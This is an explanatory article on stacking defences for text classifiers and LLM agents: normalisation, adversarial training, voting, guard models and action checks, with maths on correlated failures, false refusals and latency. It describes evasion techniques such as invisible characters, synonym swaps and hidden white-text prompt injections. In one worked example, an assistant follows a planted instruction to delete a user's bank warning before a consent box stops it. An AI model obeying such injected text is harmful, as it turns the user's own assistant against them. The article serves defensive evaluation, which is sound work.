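# Combining Several Defences for Text Models in One Pipeline: Joint Evaluation and Latency Cost

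## Text defences and how they are chained together

A text defence is a method that keeps a text-processing system working properly when people write text to deceive it. The system may be a text classifier, which labels a message, for example as "spam" or "not spam", or a large language model (LLM), which writes a reply. An LLM connected to tools such as mailboxes and web browsers is called an agent, and it can send mail or delete files as well as write. The problem is older than chatbots, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites two studies from 2004 that showed how to fool spam filters. NIST calls this an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input, often very slightly, so that a trained model gives it the wrong label.

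Operators rarely rely on one defence. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the route of an ordinary text message. A firewall at the phone network checks routing data and volume, a content filter may examine the text, and an app on the recipient's phone may classify the message again. A chain like this is a pipeline, or stack, and each defence in it is a stage. The stages differ in which kinds of disguised messages they can detect and in how long they take.

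### One spam message in six disguises

The table shows six ways to get a message past a filter while a human reader still understands it. The example message is "You have won a free prize. Call 555 0142 to claim it."

| Attack | The message afterwards | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Character edit | You have won a fr ee pr1ze. Call 555 0142 to claim it. | Split one word with a space, put a digit for a letter in another |
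| Look-alike character | Looks the same on screen | Replaced the "e" in "free" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape |
| Invisible character | Looks the same on screen | Put a zero-width space inside "prize" |
| Synonym substitution | You have won a complimentary reward. Call 555 0142 to claim it. | Swapped the words that filters watch for |
| Paraphrase | Your number came up in our draw. Ring 555 0142 and we will send what you are owed. | Rewrote the whole message |
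| Hidden instruction | Looks the same on screen | Added a line in white type on white, telling any AI system to rate the message harmless |

Character tricks work by changing how the tokenizer, the program that prepares text for a language model, splits a message into pieces. The pieces come from a fixed list, mostly common words and fragments of rarer ones. "Prize" is usually a single piece, but a zero-width space inside it breaks it into fragments that rarely appear in the spam the classifier was trained on. In their visible attacks, Salman and colleagues changed at most one character per word, and only in the 500 most common spam words. They left links and phone numbers alone because a scam needs those to work. They also tested which invisible tricks survive delivery by sending ten messages of each type to an Android phone and an iPhone over both SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor.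 Zero-width and look-alike characters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted control characters that reverse the reading direction.

Microsoft (2026) found criminals already using the method in a high-volume phishing campaign. The sender split words such as "funding" with invisible characters so that email filters would not recognise them. Detections rose sharply from 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

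Synonym swaps and paraphrases leave no odd characters for a spell checker to find. TextFooler, an attack covered in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022), identifies the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces them with synonyms until the label changes. A paraphrase also changes the sentence structure, so it can leave hardly any of the original words in place.

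Hidden instructions work only on a model that follows instructions. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. In NIST's taxonomy this is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text in an email or web page that the victim's own LLM later processes. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), which tests such attacks on LLM-based phishing detectors, describes a "perceptual asymmetry", in which the detector processes hidden text that the human visitor does not see. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that nearly all the prompt injections the email security firm Sublime Security has seen in real mail try to make an AI security tool return a harmless verdict, though this is one vendor's view of the mail it handles.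 In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user of the LLM writes the hostile prompt, to get round the limits on what the model will answer.

### Where each kind of defence acts

Normalisation rewrites the text before it reaches the tokenizer. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normaliser that splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If a word has too many and does not look like a web address, the normaliser replaces the marks with spaces and rejoins stray single letters. It also uses a lookup table to turn look-alike Unicode characters into plain ones, and a list of search patterns to restore common abusive words partly masked with asterisks. It leaves "Th!s is @ugmented tex7" and ordinary typos unchanged. In the prize message, it would undo the Cyrillic letter and the zero-width space but miss "pr1ze", the synonyms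 and the paraphrase.

No normaliser can be complete, because written language has no single standard form. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that "labor" and "labour" are both correct. Normalisation also adds time to every request. Bitton and colleagues report processing about 77 texts a second on one server, and they used only string operations because methods that relied on word meaning would have needed too much computing.

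Adversarial training changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned from data. The developer attacks the model during training, adds the attacked examples to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats. The finished model is no larger than before and answers just as fast, but repeatedly generating attacks during training takes a lot of computation. NIST notes that the hardened model usually does worse on clean text. Goyal and colleagues stress that it also remains vulnerable to kinds of attack that were not in its training. When a new trick appears, the developer has to collect examples, retrain and redeploy, whereas a normaliser needs only one more function. Bitton and colleagues recommend using both normalisation, to counter character tricks, and retraining, to counter changes of wording.

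Ensembles act on the decision by combining the answers of several models that process the same message, or of one model that processes several altered copies of it. For *k* classifiers of which *v* vote "spam", Salman and colleagues compare three rules: flag the message if *v* ≥ 1 (minority voting), if *v* > *k*/2 (majority), or only if *v* = *k* (consensus). If "pr1ze" fools two classifiers out of three, minority voting still catches the message, while majority and consensus let it through. However, minority voting also blocks a legitimate message whenever any single classifier mistakes it for spam.

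For LLMs, altered copies are the more common form. SmoothLLM, which NIST lists among the defences against direct attacks, makes several randomly changed copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. RA-LLM, which *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) includes in its catalogue, deletes random parts of the prompt and checks whether the model still reacts the same way. Both assume that random changes are more likely to disrupt a carefully crafted attack string than an honest request. Five copies require five model runs per request, although a server with spare capacity can run them in parallel.

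A guard model is a separate model that classifies a request or a response as allowed or not. Meta's Prompt Guard screens incoming prompts. Screening the output helps because a useful answer is usually in plain language, however the attacker disguised the request. Self-Defense has the LLM check its own answer instead of using a separate model. A fixed rule is enough when the forbidden content is known exactly. For example, the output filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) searches each reply for the secret text. Every guard call adds a model run to the request. NIST warns that guards may fail together with the model they check, and the benefit of chaining defences depends heavily on how often this happens.

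In an agent, a defence can also check each action after the model proposes it and before it is carried out. *guardscope* (2026) lists several systems that do this, including GuardAgent, which turns a written safety request into code that checks the agent's actions, and ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents and checks the sequence of actions against them. Simpler controls need no model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) prefers them wherever a rule can express the aim, such as a list of permitted network addresses, read-only access by default, a transaction limit, or a person's approval for anything irreversible. Checking a list adds almost no latency, but waiting for a person's approval can take minutes.

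### One email through five stages

Google runs a stack of this kind around its LLM, Gemini, when it works with a user's mail and documents. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions in the mail, added text that reminds the model to stick to the user's task, a filter that removes suspicious links from the answer, and a confirmation box before risky operations such as deleting calendar events. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that fixed rules are also useful because a configuration change can block a new attack faster than retraining a model can.

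For example, a user might ask a simpler assistant with five stages to summarise the day's mail. One email contains the prize message. The sender has put a zero-width space into "prize", hidden the offer in a copied newsletter, and added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to delete the latest warning from the reader's bank.

1. The normaliser removes the zero-width space. The white line consists of ordinary letters, so it stays.
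2. An adversarially trained spam classifier scores the email between 0 and 1. It blocks anything above 0.9 and sends anything below 0.1 straight to the assistant. The newsletter padding brings this email to 0.6, so it goes to a vote.
3. Three further classifiers vote by majority. Two of them vote "not spam", and the assistant's LLM receives the email. It writes a summary and, following the white line, proposes to delete the bank's message.
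4. A guard model classifies the summary as harmless, and allows it.
5. The action check has a rule that no deletion goes ahead without the user's consent. A box appears on the screen, and the puzzled user clicks "No".

The attack fails, although the classifier, the vote and the guard model all missed it. Each stage also changes what the next one receives. The classifier works on cleaned text. The voters get only the emails that the classifier could not decide. These are harder than average, so a test of the vote on all incoming mail would overstate how well it does in the pipeline. The pipeline is a cascade because it sends only the doubtful cases to the slower stage, which saves time on the rest.

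The order also matters. If the classifier worked on the raw email and the LLM on the cleaned one, they would be checking different texts, and attackers look for such mismatches. In the SaTML CTF 2024 competition, participants attacked LLMs protected by several layers: standing instructions to the model, a filter written in Python and a second LLM used as a filter. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, sorts the successful bypasses into four classes. Two of them, writing text as character codes and splitting words into pieces, can hide words from a keyword filter, but an LLM can still decode them. Maloyan lists input normalisation among the countermeasures.

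### Measures of protection and of cost

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a system labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the same share after an attacker has altered the inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), for example, one classifier labelled 443 of 498 emails correctly, a clean accuracy of 88.96%. The attack skipped the 55 emails that were already misclassified and flipped 374 of the other 443, a success rate of 84.42%. That left 69 of 498 correct, an accuracy under attack of 13.86%. Dividing the 374 successes by all 498 emails would have given a success rate of 75%, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same kind of denominator.

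Evaluators of a pipeline also need to state the attacker's goal, because an attack can defeat one defence and still fail, like the email above, which got past the spam filter but achieved nothing. Google measures the end result. Gavish describes how the company runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications through the whole system, with and without the defence being tested.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a spam filter's errors are missed spam or blocked legitimate messages. One freely available spam model that Salman and colleagues tested scored 84% on an equal mix of the two. It passed 99.7% of the legitimate messages but let through 32% of the spam. A false refusal is the opposite error, in which the system blocks a legitimate input or leaves it unanswered. The three phone apps in the same study wrongly flagged about 4%, 8% and 13% of legitimate messages. For someone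 who receives 50 legitimate messages a day, the app with the lowest rate would flag about two of them and the app with the highest would flag six or seven.

Latency is the time one request takes. Operators report it as a mean, a median or a high percentile. A P90 of 800 milliseconds means that nine in ten requests finish within 0.8 seconds. Throughput is the number of requests a system can handle per second on given hardware. Systems with the same throughput can have different latencies. A server that handles 77 texts a second takes 13 milliseconds per text if it processes them one at a time, but if it processes them in batches of 77, every sender waits a full second.

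### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All the protection figures depend on what the attacker can learn. A fixed attack is a text written in advance that does not change in response to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. The same tool can produce both. Researchers who run TextFooler on an undefended classifier, save the altered messages and feed them to a pipeline are testing a fixed attack. If they run TextFooler against the pipeline itself, so that each new synonym depends on the pipeline's last answer, the attack is adaptive.

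Attackers can adapt without inside knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, whereas a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. An exercise by Bitton and colleagues covered both kinds of attack. Security specialists first wrote disguised hate speech based on what they had seen online, then tried to beat the normaliser after receiving its code.

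Defences that look strong against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. NIST describes one team whose adaptive attacks got past all 13 published defences they targeted. Guard models also become less effective when attackers spread their instructions over several turns of a conversation, as *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an attacker that learned from each round of replies broke every defence that relied on the model to obey its instructions, and only the output filter stopped it. That filter knew the exact secret to look for, an advantage that a filter for something open-ended, such as spam, doesn't have.

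Real attackers sometimes use simpler methods. NIST cites an analysis of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The analysis found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimising against the detector. That evidence covers only images and one product, but the sender of the campaign that Microsoft found also used a known trick, taken from research on prompt injection. Fixed attacks are a reasonable stand-in for this kind of spam, but a poor one for an attacker who can query the filter repeatedly and has money at stake.

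## The probability of getting past several defences at once

The usual argument for chaining defences is that their miss rates multiply. If two stages each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks should get past both, and a third such stage should reduce that to 0.8%. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, applies this argument to the checks that run before an AI agent carries out an action. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and an LLM judge missed 10.5%, so together they should miss about 1.4%.

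Multiplying is correct only if the stages fail independently, meaning that knowing one stage missed an attack does not change the chance that the other misses it too. Using different suppliers or techniques does not guarantee independence. For example, two spam filters from rival companies may have learned from the same public messages, and a trick absent from those messages could fool both. Yang found that the rules and the judge together missed close to the predicted 1.4%, whereas two LLM judges together missed almost five times as much as multiplication predicted.

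### Two stages and one message

Let X₁ be 1 if the first stage misses a harmful message and 0 if it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second stage. Their averages over many messages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both stages miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore:

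joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two stages that each miss 20% of attacks, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. If the stages are independent (ρ = 0), 4% of attacks get past both. At ρ = 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%, which is three times as high. The second stage then catches only 40% of the attacks that the first one missed, although it catches 80% of all attacks.

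Adding the second stage still cuts the leak from 20% to 12%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply the formula to jailbreak defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and point out that correlation shrinks the gain from a second stage without removing it. The gain disappears only if the second stage catches nothing that the first lets through.

The formula also requires a yes-or-no answer for every message, so a tester has to decide how to count messages that a stage sends to a person for review. When Yang switched from counting these messages as caught to counting them as missed, five conclusions reversed.

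Two stages can have a modest correlation even when every attack that gets past the better one also gets past the weaker one. If the better stage misses 5% of attacks and the weaker one misses 40%, the pair then misses 5%, the worst possible result, because the weaker stage adds nothing. Yet the correlation is only 0.28, since the weaker stage also misses many attacks that the better one catches. For p₁ ≤ p₂, the highest possible correlation is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), which reaches 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Yang therefore reports each correlation together with its ratio to this maximum. The correlation also has a lower limit, because a joint miss rate cannot be negative. For two stages that each miss 20% of attacks, the limit is −0.25, which occurs when each stage catches everything the other misses.

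With three or more stages, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many attacks get past the whole pipeline. For example, each attack might use one of four equally common tricks, A to D. The first stage misses A and B, the second misses A and C, and the third misses A and D. Each stage misses half of all attacks. Any two stages both miss only trick A, a quarter of the total, as they would if they were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Three independent stages would let through an eighth of the attacks, but this pipeline lets through a quarter, because all three stages miss trick A and the third catches nothing that the first two both miss.

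### How many independent stages a pipeline is worth

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent stages of average quality that would leak as much as the real pipeline. The average is the geometric mean, g, which for *k* stages is the *k*-th root of the product of their miss rates. Since n independent stages leak gⁿ, solving for n gives:

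n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two stages at 20% with a correlation of 0.5, n = ln(0.12) / ln(0.2), or about 1.3, so together they protect about as well as 1.3 independent stages at 20%. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation between two stages that each miss 20% | Joint miss rate | Share of the first stage's misses that the second catches | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
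|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 1.32 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% | 1.14 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 1.00 |

The idea comes from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat's diversity by the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity.

A pipeline never lets through more attacks than its best stage would alone, so n has a floor of ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g), which can be above 1. With miss rates of 5% and 40%, g is about 0.14 and the floor is 1.53. At that floor the weaker stage adds no protection, though a reader might take "1.5 layers" to mean that it adds half a layer. Yang therefore prints the floor beside each value and rescales the result as (n − floor) / (*k* − floor), which is 0 for complete overlap and 1 for independence. This rescaling breaks down when one stage is very weak, because the floor is then too close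 to *k*. One blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions it should have stopped, which put the floor for its pairs with LLM judges at 1.83 to 1.88, where independence would give 2. If no attack in the test gets past every stage, the test gives only a lower bound for n, which depends on the size of the test.

A high n does not make a pipeline safe. Two independent stages that each miss half of all attacks have n = 2 and let through 25% of attacks, while two stages that both miss the same 5% have n = 1 and let through only 5%.

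### False refusals add up

An attack has to get past every stage, but so does a legitimate message. If five stages each wrongly block 1% of legitimate messages, independently of one another, the pipeline blocks 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% of them. Out of 10,000 legitimate messages, that is about 490, compared with 100 for a single stage.

Correlation between stages helps the operator when the messages are legitimate. If each of five stages wrongly refuses 1% of these messages, the total stays at 1% when they all refuse the same ones and rises to 5% when they never refuse the same one. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a stage unlike the others adds the most false refusals, because it refuses requests that the rest would have let through. However, stages can be correlated on legitimate messages without being correlated on attacks, so a tester has to measure both. The ideal addition to a pipeline has a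 low correlation with the other stages on attacks and a high one on legitimate messages.

Because most traffic is legitimate, the last stages can stop few additional attacks while blocking many legitimate messages, even under the favourable assumption that stages fail independently. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack and every stage misses 20% of attacks. Adding a fifth stage lowers the share of attacks that get through from 0.16% to 0.032%, which stops one more attack per roughly 780,000 messages. Over the same traffic, the fifth stage blocks about 7,500 more legitimate messages.

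Voting changes this balance. The table shows how the three voting rules that Salman and colleagues compared would perform with three independent classifiers, each of which misses 20% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages.

| Votes needed to block a message | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

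A pipeline in which any stage can block behaves like the first row. Majority voting nearly eliminates false refusals but misses 13 times as much spam.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem when computers took over safety functions in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. One proposal was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million uses. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again now that LLMs have made code cheap to produce.

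*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

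Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, and the shared failures came from natural mistakes. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers.

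The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and they later answered critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that redundancy still helped, with majority votes among three of the programs on average ten times more reliable than a single program, although some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

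A theory from the same period explains why keeping the teams apart was not enough. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x, which amounts to the difficulty of that input. If two programs come from programmers picked independently at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

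probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the separate probabilities. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25, because they share the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

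The effect can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four are rare and harder. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring that gives 0.0000336 as the probability that two such programs fail together, but the correct figure is 0.0037, 110 times higher.

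The same reasoning applies to text filters. Suppose a third of attacks are hard. Each of two filters misses 60% of the hard attacks, independently of the other, and catches all the rest. Each filter then misses 20% of attacks overall, and both miss the same attack 12% of the time (a third of 0.6 × 0.6). This matches the joint miss rate in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, although these filters share no flaw, training data or code. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that two defences work in the same way.

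Adding members to a vote also reduces failures less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote among five programs cuts failures by a factor of about 100, but the factor would be more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Voting can even increase failures on inputs that most members get wrong. If an attack fools 60% of all models, it fools one randomly chosen model with probability 60%, a majority of three with probability 65%, and a majority of five with probability 68%. Eckhardt and Lee construct a case in which reliability is highest with seven programs and falls when more are added.

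### Stages with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all pairs that chance could produce, and a particular pair can do better. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model, by Littlewood and Miller, in which developers deliberately build the two versions in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Inputs that are hard for one version may then be easy for the other. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance between two difficulty functions, which can be negative, so the two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

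Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this model to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of an attack. Nobody can measure the difficulty of every possible attack, so they propose measuring each detector's miss rate by type of attack. For example, if half of the attacks on a spam filter are character tricks and half are paraphrases, and filter A misses 2% of the tricks and 38% of the paraphrases, it misses 20% overall.

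- Filter B has the same strengths and weaknesses as A. If they fail independently within each type, A and B together miss half of 0.02² plus half of 0.38², or 7.2%.
- Filter C has the opposite profile, missing 38% of the tricks and 2% of the paraphrases. A and C together miss 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.76%, of each type.

B and C have the same overall accuracy, but C is far more useful in combination with A. Even if their failures overlap completely within each type of attack, A and C together leak at most 2%, well below the 4% that independence would give, because the pair does at least as well on each type as its better member. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask testers to publish detection rates by type of attack instead of a single average. They also warn that the two top-ranked detectors may not make the best pair.

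### Attackers change what the numbers mean

All these calculations assume a fixed mix of attacks. Some security specialists object to using probabilities at all because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that probability describes the defender's uncertainty about which attack will come next. This reply is sound for a steady flow of spam from many senders, but weaker for a single opponent who studies the system. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the comparison with software reliability fails in that case, because an opponent can look for whatever the defences have in common. If the spammers facing filters A and B switch entirely to paraphrases, the leak doubles from 7.2% to 14.4% with no change to the filters.

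With an adaptive attacker, it is also no longer obvious what "failing together" means. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability.** The tester attacks each defence alone, with prompts tailored to that defence, and records which harmful behaviours (for example, writing a phishing email) the attacker can obtain. The defences face the same list of behaviours but different prompts.
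- **Prompt-level co-failure.** The tester gives both defences the same prompts and records how often both fail. Only this quantity fits the joint-miss formula.
- **Assembled-stack residual.** The tester attacks the complete pipeline and records the attack success rate. This is what an operator actually faces.

They are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that an earlier version of their work measured the first while describing defences that failed on the same inputs.

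Co-vulnerability and co-failure can differ greatly. For example, a pipeline might have a filter that blocks gibberish and a guard model that blocks openly harmful requests. An attacker can beat the filter with plain English and the guard with a scrambled string, so each defence, attacked alone, fails on every behaviour, and co-vulnerability is 100%. But the guard catches the plain requests and the filter catches the scrambled ones, so none of these prompts gets past both, and co-failure on them is zero. Neither figure predicts the success of an attack on the whole pipeline, because the attacker may find innocent-sounding paraphrases that beat both defences for every behaviour, or may find none.

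Testing each defence separately can also underestimate how often attacks get past the whole pipeline. Suppose two filters never block anything, and an attack that relies partly on chance succeeds on a random 70% of behaviours each time it runs. Separate runs against the two filters will both succeed on only about 49% of behaviours, because each run succeeds on a different random set. A tester who used that overlap as an estimate for the pipeline would report a leak of 49%, although an attack on the pipeline would succeed 70% of the time. The tester would therefore attribute 21 percentage points of protection to filters that provide none. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the estimate from separate attacks was too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

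### When one stage rewrites the text for the next

The formula also assumes that both stages read the same text, but a normaliser breaks this assumption because it changes the text. Suppose a batch of spam has zero-width spaces inside the telltale words. A detector that looks for odd characters misses 10% of the messages. A spam classifier misses 70% of them in their original form, but only 20% after a normaliser removes the hidden spaces. Multiplying the two miss rates on the original text gives a prediction that 7% of the spam will get past both stages.

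Neither way of assembling the three parts gives that result. With the detector first, then the normaliser and then the classifier, and if the failures are independent, the leak is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. With the normaliser first, the detector finds no odd characters and misses everything, so the leak is 20%. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat a reordered pipeline as a different system. The same problem affects false refusals. Their assembled pipeline refused some harmless prompts that every stage had accepted when tested alone.

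In general, the joint miss rate is the share of attacks that get past the first stage, multiplied by the share of those attacks that then get past the second. To measure the second share, the tester has to run the second stage on the exact rewritten text that the first stage passes on.

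## How stages add up in latency and throughput

Every stage that lowers the leak also takes time. When stages run in series, each waits for the one before it, so their times add up. When they run in parallel on separate hardware, the request waits only for the slowest, but the operator pays for the computing time of all of them. A classifier that reads normalised text has to wait for the normaliser, but two classifiers that read the same text can run in parallel.

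In a cascade, only some requests reach the later stages. If stage *i* takes time tᵢ per request and a share qᵢ of all requests reaches it, the latency is:

- in series: t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ
- in parallel: the largest of t₁, t₂, …, tₖ
- in a cascade, on average: q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₖtₖ

For example, a pipeline might have a normaliser that takes 1 ms, a small classifier that takes 8 ms and a guard model that takes 60 ms. Running all three in sequence on every request takes 69 ms. If the classifier settles 90% of requests and escalates the other 10% to the guard, the mean falls to 1 + 8 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 ms. Nine in ten requests then take 9 ms and the rest take 69 ms, so the median is 9 ms and the P95 is 69 ms. Escalation also depends on the input, so a user who writes in a dialect that was rare in the classifier's training data may wait for the guard every time.

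Running the classifier and the guard in parallel would cut the longest wait from 69 ms to 61 ms, but the guard would then have to process every request, which is ten times as much work.

Voting has the same problem. Five classifiers that take 8 ms each can vote in 8 ms if each has its own server, but every message uses 40 ms of computing time. A server that could label 125 messages a second with one classifier could label only 25 with the vote, and restoring the original throughput takes five servers. The vote is also slower than a typical classifier because it waits for the slowest one. If each classifier finishes within 10 ms nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five do so only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. A majority vote can return its answer once three classifiers agree, but this saves little computation because the other two have already started.

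### When the first stage is too slow

A cascade is faster on average than sending everything to the slower model only if t₁ < (1 − q)t₂, where q is the share that the first stage escalates. In the example, 8 ms is well below 0.9 × 60 = 54 ms.

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a cascade that fails this test. Its first stage runs on an ordinary processor and settled 95% of requests. It took 38.9 ms, mostly because it split the text into words and compared it with a stored collection before classifying it. The larger model, on a specialised chip, took 21.8 ms. The cascade therefore averaged 41.6 ms, nearly twice as long as the larger model alone. It still kept 95% of requests off the specialised chip, which may be worthwhile if such chips are scarce.

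Chen sets the first stage's escalation threshold to minimise errors while keeping mean latency under a limit. Limiting the mean does not control the latency of slow cases. The cascade's mean was below 50 ms, which Chen gives as a typical limit for such systems, but its P95 was 76 ms.

### The same delay in different systems

If an LLM takes two seconds to write an answer, 69 ms of checking adds 3.5%. If a spam classifier takes 8 ms, adding the normaliser and the guard makes each message take more than eight times as long. Even the cascade nearly doubles the mean latency, from 8 ms to 15 ms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) therefore sets its latency budget as a fixed fraction of the time the host application takes, which gives a P90 target of under 100 ms for each guard call.

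Comparing the added delay with a two-second answer understates its effect in two situations. First, many LLM services stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. If the first words would appear after 300 ms, a 69 ms check before the model starts lengthens that wait by 23%. Second, in an agent, the delays accumulate over the steps of a task. A 60 ms guard call before and after each of twenty steps adds 2.4 seconds in total.

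An operator can often hide the delay from the input check by running the LLM and the guard at the same time. The system holds back the LLM's output until the check is finished, so the user notices a delay only if the guard takes longer than the LLM needs to produce its first words. When the guard blocks a request, whatever the LLM has already generated is wasted. An agent can also plan an action during the check, but it has to wait for the result before carrying the action out.

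A slowdown also does more harm in a stage that takes a larger share of the total time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, gives a formula for stages in series. If a stage takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole request takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. Suppose an attack slows the guard tenfold, to 600 ms. The guard takes 2.9% of the time for the two-second answer, so that answer takes 26% longer. In the spam pipeline, the guard takes 87% of the time for a message that passes through all three stages, so that message takes 8.8 times as long.

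### Throughput, batches and queues

A stage with s servers that each handle one call at a time supports s / (qᵢtᵢ) requests a second, and the stage with the lowest limit sets the pipeline's maximum throughput. One guard server that takes 60 ms per call can make 16.7 calls a second, which supports about 167 requests a second at 10% escalation and about 28 at 60%. Between those two rates, the mean processing time triples from 15 ms to 45 ms, while the number of requests the guard can support falls to a sixth. Each classifier server supports 125 requests a second, so at 10% escalation the operator needs two of them to use the guard server fully.

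Batching raises both throughput and latency. The chips that run neural networks can process several texts together in far less time than one after another, but each request has to wait for its batch. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a small guard model processing requests one at a time took 20 ms per request and handled 51 requests a second. With batching under heavy load, it handled 148 to 194 a second, depending on the software that ran it, but the median latency rose to about half a second and the P99 latency to between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds.

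Batching helps the last stage of a cascade less than the first because fewer requests reach it. At 167 requests a second and 10% escalation, the guard receives only 17 requests a second. If its server waits 50 ms for more requests, as the server in that test could, fewer than one will arrive on average.

Queues form well before a server reaches full capacity because requests arrive irregularly. In the standard model, with random arrivals and variable processing times, the mean wait is tρ / (1 − ρ), where t is the mean time per call and ρ is the utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. The table applies this formula to the example at a steady 100 requests a second, with one guard server and enough capacity in the earlier stages.

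| Share of requests escalated | Guard utilisation | Mean wait for the guard | Mean latency of an escalated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 26 ms | 95 ms |
| 10% | 60% | 90 ms | 159 ms |
| 13% | 78% | 213 ms | 282 ms |
| 15% | 90% | 540 ms | 609 ms |
| 16% | 96% | 1,440 ms | 1,509 ms |
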